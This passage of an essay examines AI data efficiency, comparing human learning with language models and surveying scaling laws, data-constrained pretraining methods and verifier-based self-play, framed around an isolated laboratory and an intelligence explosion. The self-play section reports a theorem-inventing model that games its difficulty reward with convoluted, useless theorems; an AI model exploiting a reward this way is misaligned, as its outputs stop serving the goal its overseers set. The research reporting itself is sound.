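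So evolution can't have given people anything like the contents of a trained language model, but it could have given them a small amount of very valuable information. Dwarkesh thinks evolution found good settings for learning and good "loss functions", which define the goals of learning.

Sensory data complicates the comparison more, because nobody agrees on how to count it. Dwarkesh estimates that including sights and sounds would bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. The June 2026 LessWrong essay that tries to explain away the gap estimates that by age 12 the eyes have sent the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits, roughly 15 times the information in the largest openly documented text collections. At 4 bits per token, this would equal 600 trillion tokens, and the child would have had more data than the model.

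Dwarkesh and Steven Byrnes both point out that people who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data and are just as intelligent as everyone else. That is a good reason to doubt that the sheer volume of sensory data explains human learning. But blind people can still hear, touch things and feel what happens when they move them, so their case doesn't show that words alone would be enough.

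Dwarkesh adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. The claim seems doubtful for those who grow up among fluent signers.

Rein's isolated laboratory could partly make up for a lack of senses, because its archive could include an enormous amount of video. It would have much less data on touch, and none on what would have happened if the people in the videos had done something else.

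### What people bring to a new game

A person who picks up an unfamiliar video game already knows that ladders are for climbing and spikes are dangerous. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a simple game where the player must fetch a key and reach a door, then redrew it to hide various clues. The layout and the shortest route to the door stayed the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

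| What the redrawn game hid | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What the objects were | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces a player could stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders looking alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| What the objects were, and where they were | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these | 20 | 40 |

In the hardest version, people moved almost at random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing.

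It's less clear how much of the gap between people and AI this explains. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal graphics and 6,500 with disguised ones. A reinforcement learning program needed about 4 million either way, so disguising the graphics cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

The full game was too hard for the program, so there is no direct comparison for the hardest version. If people had slowed down elevenfold in the smaller game too, their advantage would still have been about 120-fold. People kept some knowledge even in the hardest version, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves the character left. The program is also from 2018. According to the LessWrong essay, a newer one that plans with a learned simulator beats the human baseline on a typical Atari game after two hours of play, although it still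 does terribly on some games.

Prior knowledge can also be a handicap. When Dubey and colleagues gave people a game with a robot and a princess, the players went straight to the princess, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. People learn games quickly partly because other people designed them, so their speed is weak evidence about how quickly anyone could learn in a field where human intuitions are wrong.

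### Learning in a session and learning in training

Trained language models have prior knowledge too. A model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the documentation once. In a reply to Dwarkesh, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, oneill c accepts the million-fold figure but objects that it measures "the wrong loop". On this view, pre-training is a wasteful way to produce a learner, and we should compare how an educated adult and a trained model handle something new.

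That comparison is fairer, but the gap remains. Dwarkesh points out that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while reinforcement learning can have a pre-trained model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. He adds that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, though he gives no measurements for this comparison. A laboratory may also want a more reliable skill than a student gets from one problem.

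A model also doesn't retain what it learns in a session. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers update a model by retraining it on the old material together with the new, which it compares to retaking a whole driving course to learn parallel parking. So learning within a session is a good substitute for reading a manual, but a poor one for ten years of work experience on a hospital ward.

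Children, by contrast, seem to get better at learning as they get older. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power, κ. If κ is 1, each month of hearing language counts equally. Frank estimated κ at 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, the odds rise almost sevenfold between 20 and 24 months, compared with a rise of a fifth if κ were 1.

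Frank then trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ values were around 1. Language models can learn from a few examples in a session, but usually only after training on vastly more text than a child hears.

Frank suggests that children use the language they know to work out what new words mean. Their memory and processing speed also improve as the brain matures, and the parents' reports partly reflect how well children can speak. If using known language is the main explanation, AI might acquire the same ability from better training on existing data. Frank's evidence comes from fitting a statistical model and can't show whether it is the main explanation.

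### What a bigger model could save

The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Dwarkesh puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to about one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger, and larger models need less data to reach the same performance. The brain's size might therefore explain why humans learn from less data than models do, even if the brain's learning algorithm is no better.

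The Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, gives a way to check this. It estimates a language model's loss L, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from its number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too small a model and too little data. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs.

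Suppose a laboratory divides its computing power optimally between model size and training data. How much less data would it need to reach the same loss if its model could have unlimited parameters?

1. Training takes computing power roughly proportional to N × D. At the best split, making the model 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller leaves the loss unchanged. This requires a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.
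2. The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
3. With unlimited parameters, the size term disappears. The data term can then grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before the loss is back where it started.
4. The data term is proportional to 1/D^b, so the laboratory can divide its data by (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the original constants, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, an infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected constants, 0.3478 and 0.3658, reduce the figure to about 7. Dwarkesh puts it at "a factor of ~10". If models now need between 50,000 and a million times as much data as a person, an infinitely large model would still need thousands of times as much.

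Unlimited parameters would save more data for a laboratory that didn't start from the best split between parameters and data. Many laboratories train smaller models on extra data because small models are cheaper to run. If a laboratory used ten times the optimal data for its model's size, unlimited parameters would cut the data it needs about 29-fold with either set of constants, which is still far too little to explain the gap between models and humans.

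The formula is less trustworthy for anything like a brain, because the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter and a person has only about 0.000002 words per synapse. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly only for five runs with very little data per parameter, the lowest with less than 0.4 tokens. For unknown reasons, some of those runs had much higher losses than other runs with similar computing power, which suggests that a larger model may reduce the need for data even less than the formula implies.

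The law's form may also be wrong. In the Chinchilla law, a larger model does nothing to reduce the loss from scarce data. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which size and data interact, and this law mostly predicts unseen training runs better. That law could give a different limit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the original advice on how to split computing power, but what happens with unlimited parameters is a much more extreme question. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions significantly.

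Above all, the calculation only covers making current models bigger. A different training algorithm would have different constants, so the calculation doesn't limit how little data such an algorithm could need. Halving B alone would cut the data needed about 7-fold with the corrected constants, as much as unlimited parameters would. The law also assumes that the model sees fresh text once, so it leaves out any gains from repeating or rewriting a corpus.

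*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests one way size could matter much more. It hypothesizes that brains are enormously oversized networks that learn from small amounts of varied, carefully filtered data, making very large adjustments. If so, AI would need to be trained differently to benefit from being as large as a brain.

### Byrnes and the case that the gap dissolves

Byrnes believes that much better algorithms remain to be discovered, largely because of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, which Byrnes thinks all run more or less the same algorithm. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about this algorithm. Byrnes argues that programmers could use a correct and complete theory to build software that sees, talks and runs companies, but that the theories have so far produced only toy models.

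Byrnes agrees that it's unfair to compare a teenager's driving practice with Waymo's mileage and ignore the rest of the teenager's life. As a fairer test, Byrnes proposes giving any general learning algorithm known today the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of practice in a real car. Byrnes is confident that it wouldn't drive as well as a person, because if it could, the car companies would have used this much easier method.

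The LessWrong essay attributes most of the gap to bad comparisons, which match people with years of experience against untrained networks, and large brains against small models. Tesla's in-car computer, for example, has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion compressed parameters, which is thousands of times fewer than the brain's synapses. The Chinchilla law partly supports the point about size, since a model that is too small can't reach a given loss with any amount of data. Laboratories also had little reason to use less text while it was plentiful.

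According to the essay, the remaining gap comes from a few missing pieces that researchers already roughly understand, such as learned simulators for planning and ways to keep learning after release, though most would require extra computing power.

The essay's argument about the most extreme ratios is convincing, and Dubey and colleagues' experiment supports it. The argument is weaker against Byrnes's driving test, which does count the teenager's earlier experience. The essay's appeal to the brain's size is also weak for language models, because even unlimited parameters would save little data. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Byrnes also expects the missing algorithm to involve planning with a learned model of the world.

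They mainly disagree about computing power. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave 75% odds that one high-end gaming PC of the time could run a human-level AI, not counting training. A commenter on a later post by Byrnes estimates that a brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, which would cost about $200,000 to buy. Besiroglu and colleagues discuss training runs of 10^26 operations, over 300 times as many. If these figures are about right, the brain uses less data and less computation than such training runs, and using data more efficiently needn't require more chips. However, estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude.

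Byrnes objects that some of the essay's techniques, such as replaying old experience many times, can't explain how the brain learns, because a person replaying a memory isn't taking in anything new. But Byrnes allows that these techniques are useful to someone with plenty of computing power and strictly limited data, which is the position of Rein's laboratory. So the essay could still be right about what the laboratory should do, even if it is wrong about the brain.

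Little of AI's recent progress has come from more human-like learning. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a study of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data accounted for more of the improvement in pre-training than better designs did. Patel still lists how quickly people master unfamiliar video games as a key difference between humans and current AI.

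Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, still expects superintelligence soon. He predicts that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. AI has already solved famous problems in mathematics without learning as efficiently as people do, and he thinks much of AI research is similar enough to mathematics for the same approach to work.

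### Human level and beyond

Humans are strong evidence that a learner can become an expert from a few hundred million words, together with its senses and some practice. Even if there are 10,000 occupations and each requires a separate lifetime's worth of language, an algorithm that learned from as few words as a person does would need only 2 trillion words to learn them all. That is less than 1% of the estimated stock of good public text.

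Human learning is much weaker evidence that a learner could learn from so little data if it had only a fixed record, because people choose much of their own data, which can be a large advantage. Suppose a machine fails above some unknown setting between 0 and 1,000. Someone who can choose which settings to try will find the limit to within one unit in about ten tries, by halving the range each time, while someone who has only records of random settings will need about a thousand. A fixed record can make up for this only where it contains plenty of relevant data.

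A learner may be able to go beyond human level on the same data. People who grow up with similar schooling and books differ greatly in what they achieve, so the amount of data doesn't determine how far a learner gets. People can also create things they weren't taught. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to learn from created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language. But this worked because the rules of a grammar are whatever its users agree on, and a group can't find out a drug's side effects by agreeing on them.

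People who learned more about nature than earlier generations usually had new observations as well as new ideas. Patel suggests testing AI by training it only on material from before 1700 and seeing how quickly it works out general relativity. Like the superintelligence watching Yudkowsky's falling apple, the AI might think of the theory but couldn't confirm it, because nobody had made the necessary measurements by 1700.

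## What experiments get out of a fixed body of text

Human learning suggests that a better algorithm could learn far more from each word, but it doesn't show how to build one. Several research groups have taken a more direct approach by fixing the amount of text, using much more computation on it than usual and measuring how much the model improves. These experiments are the closest thing to a test of Rein's condition, though on a small scale.

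Many of these experiments express the result as a data-efficiency multiple. If the ordinary method needs a billion tokens to reach a given loss and a new method needs 200 million, the multiple is five. The loss is measured on unseen text of the same kind as the training text, so the multiple shows how much a method helps when there is too little text, but gives little evidence of whether it can make up for knowledge that the text leaves out.

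### Repeating the text

The simplest way to get more out of a text is to train on it again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that each extra pass helps, but less than the one before. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes. Training on the same text for up to about four passes was nearly as good as training on fresh text, and the returns fell rapidly after about 40.

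*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison, between a model trained twice on 200 billion tokens and another trained once on 400 billion different tokens. The two models' average scores on question-answering tests differed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens already accounts for repeating the data, so any further gain has to come from methods that do better than repetition.

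### Heavier regularisation and ensembles

A model that trains on the same text too many times overfits, memorising that text and getting worse at predicting new text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to avoid this when computing power is unlimited. They trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, an amount that would normally suit a model with about 10 million parameters.

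With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which discourages the model from fitting chance patterns in the text. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With stronger weight decay, bigger models kept doing better, and the largest did as well as the ordinary recipe would with 2.09 times as much text.

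Ensembles did better still. To build one, a developer trains several models separately on the same text, from different random starting points, and averages their predictions. Each model tends to pick up somewhat different features of the text. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and its multiple was 3.75. The paper's better-known figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

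Even a fivefold saving in data corresponds to a fairly modest improvement in prediction. In the paper's fitted curves, the loss has a floor of about 1.9, and the part above the floor is proportional to 1/D^0.235, where D is the number of tokens. The extrapolated ensemble lowers the loss from 3.75 to 3.17, which removes about a third of the part above the floor. By the same formula, a 50,000-fold saving, the low end of the gap in data use between models and people, would require dividing that part by about 13 (50,000^0.235).

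The extrapolated multiple was above five at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the curves predict roughly the same multiple for larger datasets. But the largest training sets of 2024 were already about ten thousand times bigger than the largest one in these experiments.

Ensembles take a lot of compute to use because every member has to process every word. Kim and colleagues reduced this with distillation. They had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one new model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of its advantage. Training on a model's output alone can make models worse, but mixing in the original text avoided this.

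Even a single model could be used to train a new model of the same size that outperformed it. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the first model had extracted only part of the information in the text. One theory is that the new model combines the first model's features with those it learns itself, much like a small ensemble.

The paper also reports a multiple of 17.5 for mathematics, but that figure needs more caution. The researchers further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens with the standard settings. Those settings seem to have been poor for small datasets, since smaller batches and repetition alone raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from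 30.6% to 35.8%.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public contest to train the best model on 100 million tokens, has since gone further. By March 2026, an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total performed as well as a standard model would with a billion tokens, ten times as many. The contest has separate tracks for different computing budgets, from 15 minutes on an eight-chip machine to practically no limit.

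The tenfold gain took only a few weeks, which is some of the little evidence available about r_D, the rate at which research reduces the need for data. It seems to support Rein's view. But the contestants started with a recipe that wasn't designed for scarce data, and they could get much of the improvement by using more computation, so the next tenfold gain will probably be harder.

### Diffusion models

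A diffusion language model learns to fill in blanks, whereas an ordinary language model learns to predict the next token. The training program hides a random selection of tokens, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same document provides many different prediction tasks.

In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), Ni, Liu and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of Python code, repeated about 150 times for a total of about 1.5 trillion tokens. It eventually overtook an ordinary autoregressive model trained with the same data and computing budget. Another diffusion model, with a billion parameters and a billion tokens of text, scored over 33% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained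 Settings* (2025) likewise found that diffusion models outperform autoregressive ones once there is enough computation.

It's less clear that diffusion itself causes the gain. Ni and colleagues say that adding noise to an ordinary model's training helps but can't close the gap. But *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the gain to the random hiding of tokens, and finds that ordinary models do as well or better with similar random hiding and weight decay. If that's right, diffusion and heavy regularisation largely produce the same gain, and a laboratory can't expect to get it twice by using both.

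### Having a model rewrite the text

A model can also turn one document into several that express the same content differently. Developers generally try to stop it from making things up. The instructions in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), for instance, forbid claims that aren't in the original text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had an 8-billion-parameter model rephrase each of 164,000 web documents 32 times. They then trained a 300-million-parameter model on the originals and the rephrasings. This multiplied data efficiency by 1.48, on top of the gains from repetition and heavy regularisation. Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadocument" raised the multiple to 1.64. It rose to 1.80 when the larger model instead inserted passages of reasoning connecting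 each part of the original document to the next.

The rephrasing model came from outside the experiment, though, and had trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so its rewrites could have added information from that training. An experiment in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) suggests how large this effect can be. An outside model that had trained on a lot of code rewrote ordinary web pages. A new model needed 37% fewer bits to predict code when these rewrites made up about a third of its training text. Much of that improvement presumably came from the outside model's training rather than from the web pages.

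Roberts and colleagues also ran a version without this problem. They trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens and had it turn those documents into mathematical explanations, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials. They then trained new models of the same size as the rewriter on the originals and the rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, these models beat the best model trained only on the originals. At the largest size, repeating the originals made the model worse after three passes.

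### Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining

Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining goes beyond rephrasing by using connections between documents. It has three steps:

1. Find pairs of related documents in the collection, such as the paper that introduced the Transformer and a program that implements it.
2. Train a model to write the second document in each pair when given the first.
3. Give this model documents from the whole collection, have it write new related ones, and train a new model on the old and new documents together.

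The generated texts can be very different from paraphrases. For example, the model used a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego to write an essay about espresso machines and beans. The only outside help was a small model that found the pairs of related texts.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens. The baseline model was trained on 10 billion tokens of real text, repeated 20 times. The second model was trained on the same text repeated 12.5 times, plus 75 billion synthetic tokens. The third was trained on 200 billion tokens of real text without repetition. The baseline averaged 47.7% on question-answering tests, the second model scored 2.3 percentage points higher than the baseline, and the third scored 5.5 points higher. The method therefore achieved 42% of the gain from using 20 times as much real text.

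With 50 billion real tokens and a training budget of a trillion tokens, it recovered 49%. Yang's thesis, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), reports up to 60% in a later run with a 6-billion-parameter model.

Four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, so about five times as much real text, repeated four times, should have provided nearly all of the gain from a twentyfold increase. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of text, recovering 42% to 60% of that gain is equivalent to having roughly 2 to 2.6 times as much real text (5^0.42 to 5^0.6), not 12 times as much (60% of 20).

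In the larger experiment, the method also recovered only about a sixth of the available gain in predicting web text, compared with about half in the smaller one. An automated check found factual errors in 15% of the synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 9% in the larger, compared with 2% of the real documents.

Yang and colleagues think the method works because Transformers are poor at connecting facts from separate documents. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't infer that B is A. A better design might make these connections from the original documents, without synthetic ones. This explanation supports Rein's argument, because the information was already in the text and ordinary training didn't extract it.

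### Training on patterns that contain no human data

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) began training with data that had nothing to do with language. They generated it with cellular automata on a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. A small neural network with random parameters serves as the rule that updates the cells. Every sequence of grids uses a different random network, so a model can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier ones.

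The researchers kept only sequences that a standard compression program couldn't shrink by more than half, which removed the most repetitive ones. They trained models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of these sequences, and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics.

Models that weren't trained on the patterns first needed 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same result on several collections of text. In one comparison, starting with the patterns worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of real text. The benefits on reasoning tests were smaller. For example, the share of school mathematics problems that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

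The gain seems to come mainly from the attention layers, the parts of a Transformer that relate tokens to one another. Finzi's experiments had already shown that simple rules can generate data from which a limited learner can learn a lot, and here some of what the models learned carried over to language. But the patterns contain no facts about the world, and adding more of them didn't always help. With ten-state grids, the benefit peaked at an intermediate amount.

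### What the savings cost

The methods need very different amounts of computation. The table gives rough estimates based on the published settings. An "ordinary pass" means training once on the same text with a model of the size the Chinchilla law recommends, about one parameter for every 20 tokens.

| Method | Real text | Data-efficiency multiple | Approximate computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large model with heavy weight decay | 200 million tokens | 2.1 | 1,100 ordinary passes |
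| Ensemble of five such models | 200 million tokens | 3.75 | 11,000 ordinary passes |
| Slowrun ensemble | 100 million tokens | 10 | At least 3,600 ordinary passes |
| Rephrasing each document 32 times | 200 million tokens | 1.5 | 5,000 ordinary passes for the rephrasing alone |
| Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining | 10 to 50 billion tokens | Perhaps 2 to 2.6 | 8% to 25% more than repetition, plus training the writer |
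| Cellular automata | Up to 98 billion tokens | 1.3 to 1.6 | About 0.2% extra in the largest run |

Each of the five models in the ensemble is 140 times the recommended size and makes about 16 passes over the data, so training the ensemble takes about 11,000 times as much compute (140 × 16 × 5) as one pass with a single model of the recommended size. That ordinary pass would take about 2.7 × 10^26 operations on 30 trillion tokens. Training the ensemble the same way on those tokens would take about 3 × 10^30 operations, which is 30,000 times as much as a training run of 10^26 operations.

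No laboratory could do this with anything like today's chips. If software progress kept reducing the computation needed about tenfold a year, a 30,000-fold reduction would take four and a half years. An intelligence explosion might achieve that sooner, but it would also need the chips for other experiments.

Rewriting takes much less compute when the rewriter is the same size as the new model. Roberts and colleagues approximate training as 6 operations per parameter for each token, and reading and rewriting a document as 4 operations per parameter for each rewritten token. Even if every training token were a rewrite, producing the rewrites would take only two thirds as much compute as the training itself.

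### Whether the gains add up

Some of the gains combine. Larger models and ensembles work better together than separately, and Kim and colleagues (2026) found that rephrasing and megadocuments still help on top of ensembling. Training a model on the output of an identical model doesn't help on top of ensembling, perhaps because this training already works like a small ensemble.

Nobody seems to have tried all of the methods at once. If, optimistically, repetition is worth a factor of 4, infinite ensembles 5.17, megadocuments 1.8, Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining 2.6 and cellular automata 1.6, and the factors multiply, the total is about 155. If models need 50,000 to a million times as much text as people do, then with all five methods they would still need roughly 300 to 6,500 times as much. The true total is probably much lower, because several of these methods exploit the same weaknesses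 in ordinary training.

A laboratory could still benefit from algorithms that need more data than people do. The largest training sets grew about a hundredfold between 2020 and 2024. At that rate, cutting the data needed tenfold would postpone a shortage of text by about two years, which could be longer than an intelligence explosion.

None of these multiples comes from a frontier model. The largest experiment trained a model with 6 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, while the leading models have trillions of parameters. According to Roberts and colleagues, large training sets already routinely include rewritten text, but it is often produced with help from an outside model. They also found that the best proportion of rewrites rises with the computing budget, which suggests that rewriting could become more useful at larger scales. The shrinking gains in text prediction from Synthetic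 Bootstrapped Pretraining suggest the opposite.

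## Synthetic data where answers can be checked

Training a model on rewritten versions of a text helps it learn more of what the text contains, but the rewrites are rarely better than the originals. When a computer can check the answers, a laboratory can improve the model further by training it on its own rare correct answers.

### The generate-and-check loop

The method has four steps:

1. A model makes many attempts at each problem in a collection.
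2. A verifier accepts or rejects each attempt.
3. The developers train the model on the accepted attempts.
4. The improved model returns to step 1 and solves some problems that it couldn't solve before.

Suppose a model gets a certain kind of problem right 2% of the time. The chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one correct answer is about 87%. Given 1,000 such problems, the model would solve about 20 with one attempt at each, and about 870 with 100 attempts at each. By training on these correct solutions, it can learn to solve on the first attempt problems that it used to solve only occasionally.

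A laboratory can use more computing power to make up for a model's very low success rate, but not for a success rate of zero. If the model succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, about 30,000 attempts give it a 95% chance of finding at least one correct answer.

A verifier that makes mistakes does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 99% of the accepted answers are correct. That falls to 67% if the model is right 2% of the time, and to 9% if it is right 0.1% of the time. A verifier that works well on today's problems could therefore be useless on much harder ones.

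### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, the program that learned chess from the rules alone, used a loop of this kind. In each position, its neural network suggested promising moves and estimated which side would win. A search program then explored how the game might continue and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. After each game, the network trained to predict the moves the search had chosen and the game's final result. This training improved the network, which made the next search stronger.

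AlphaZero learned shogi and Go in the same way and beat leading programs in all three games. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) calls AlphaZero an early example of the self-play that researchers have since extended to language models.

Games have two advantages that most other tasks lack. The rules determine the winner without error, and a player that faces itself always has an opponent of the right strength. A language model that practises programming or mathematics needs harder problems as it improves, and the supply will run short if people have to write them all.

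### Models that write their own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single language model both write problems and solve them. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then sees only part of this and has to supply the rest, which might mean predicting the output, finding an input that leads to a given output, or writing a program that fits several examples. The computer checks the answer by running the code.

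The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, except that the reward is zero if every attempt fails. The reward is 0.875 for a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it gets right seven times in eight. This encourages the proposer to write problems that are hard but not impossible.

The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-collected problems scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on code. Larger models gained more. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, seemed to level off on the practised tasks while the others were still improving.

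The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, so the experiment shows that a trained model can improve without new problems written by humans, not that a model can do without human data altogether.

Ordinary software tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive, so a wrong program can pass them. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used formal verification instead. A proposer writes a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what a program must do. A solver writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification for every possible input, and a checker accepts the program only if the proof is valid. The table shows the results on 274 problems, which were also the starting point for the proposer's specifications.

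| Method | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples, without training | 24% | 63% |
| Training on verified solutions to the original problems | 34% | 63% |
| Adding verified solutions to invented problems | 66% | 80% |
| Adding solutions to invented problems without checking them | 32% | 61% |

Training on the original problems raised the model's success rate on the first attempt, but not within ten attempts. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) mentions that self-improvement is commonly described as "sharpening" a model towards answers it already tends to give, which fits this result. Training on the invented problems raised both rates, so it seems to have taught the model something beyond reliability. This benefit disappeared without verification.

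The model never trained on human-written solutions, but it did practise on the problems in the table. On 78 unfamiliar problems, it succeeded at the first attempt 25% of the time, compared with 11% for a model trained without invented problems. When Wilf and colleagues increased the number of invented problems from 4,000 to 32,000 per round, the success rate on the original problems rose from about 60% to 74%.

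### Where the gains level off

Longer runs of self-play often stall. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, using 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model tried to prove the theorems. For each theorem it hadn't proved, a second copy invented a related, easier one as a stepping stone.

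At first, the second copy's reward depended only on difficulty, much as in *Absolute Zero*. After millions of attempts, it was writing theorems that were hard only because they were convoluted. More than 80% of them ended in several alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the original theorems. Their conclusions were nearly ten times as long as normal. The solver could prove many of them, but this barely helped it prove the original theorems.

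Bailey and colleagues added a third copy, the Guide, to score each invented theorem for relevance and simplicity. After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the original theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters proved in four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model because it had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem.

The 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved are better evidence. Self-play with the Guide proved almost 10% of them, although it made twice as many attempts in total. Stepping stones, unlike simple repetition, can therefore help with problems that a model never or almost never solves.

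The gains still levelled off. The researchers' fitted curve approaches a limit of about 67% of the theorems, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. The estimated limit varied by 1.1 points when they refitted the curve without some of the data, so the Guide's long-run benefit may be small. The Guide also depended on human judgement, because the researchers read the invented theorems, looked for flaws and rewrote its instructions. In an isolated laboratory, AI would have to notice such flaws itself.

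Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, study when this kind of practice could continue. They treat theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. If the network is well connected, and the prover and the conjecturer meet certain conditions, inventing theorems by taking random steps through the network is enough to make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. But most of those theorems could be trivial or pointlessly complicated, so Chen and Li also propose a way to favour variety.

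Larger models also seem to keep improving through self-play for longer than smaller ones in the same experiment. In *Tool-R0* (2026), where models invented tasks that required software tools, the smaller models typically peaked around the third round and then stayed level or got slightly worse, while a model with 3 billion parameters was still improving after five rounds. In *Absolute Zero*, a model of that size was the first to level off, so there doesn't seem to be a fixed size at which self-play starts to work. The advantage of larger models is encouraging for the leading laboratories, whose models are hundreds of times larger.

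### Starting without human data

The other models had first learned from human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead started with two small networks whose parameters were random. One network, the generator, writes short computer programs, and the other, the learner, tries to predict their output. Running a program gives the correct answer, so the method needs no separate verifier.

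The generator's reward depends on whether learning from a program would push the learner further in the direction it has recently been moving. If the reward depended on difficulty alone, the generator could score highly with programs that output random noise, which is as hard to predict as possible. Noise scores badly under the actual reward because its effects on the learner have no consistent direction.

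With more computation, the learner became steadily better at predicting real text, images and music, although it had never trained on any. Progress was much slower with random programs. By round 512, the generator had produced a program for the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). Random sampling would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to find it.

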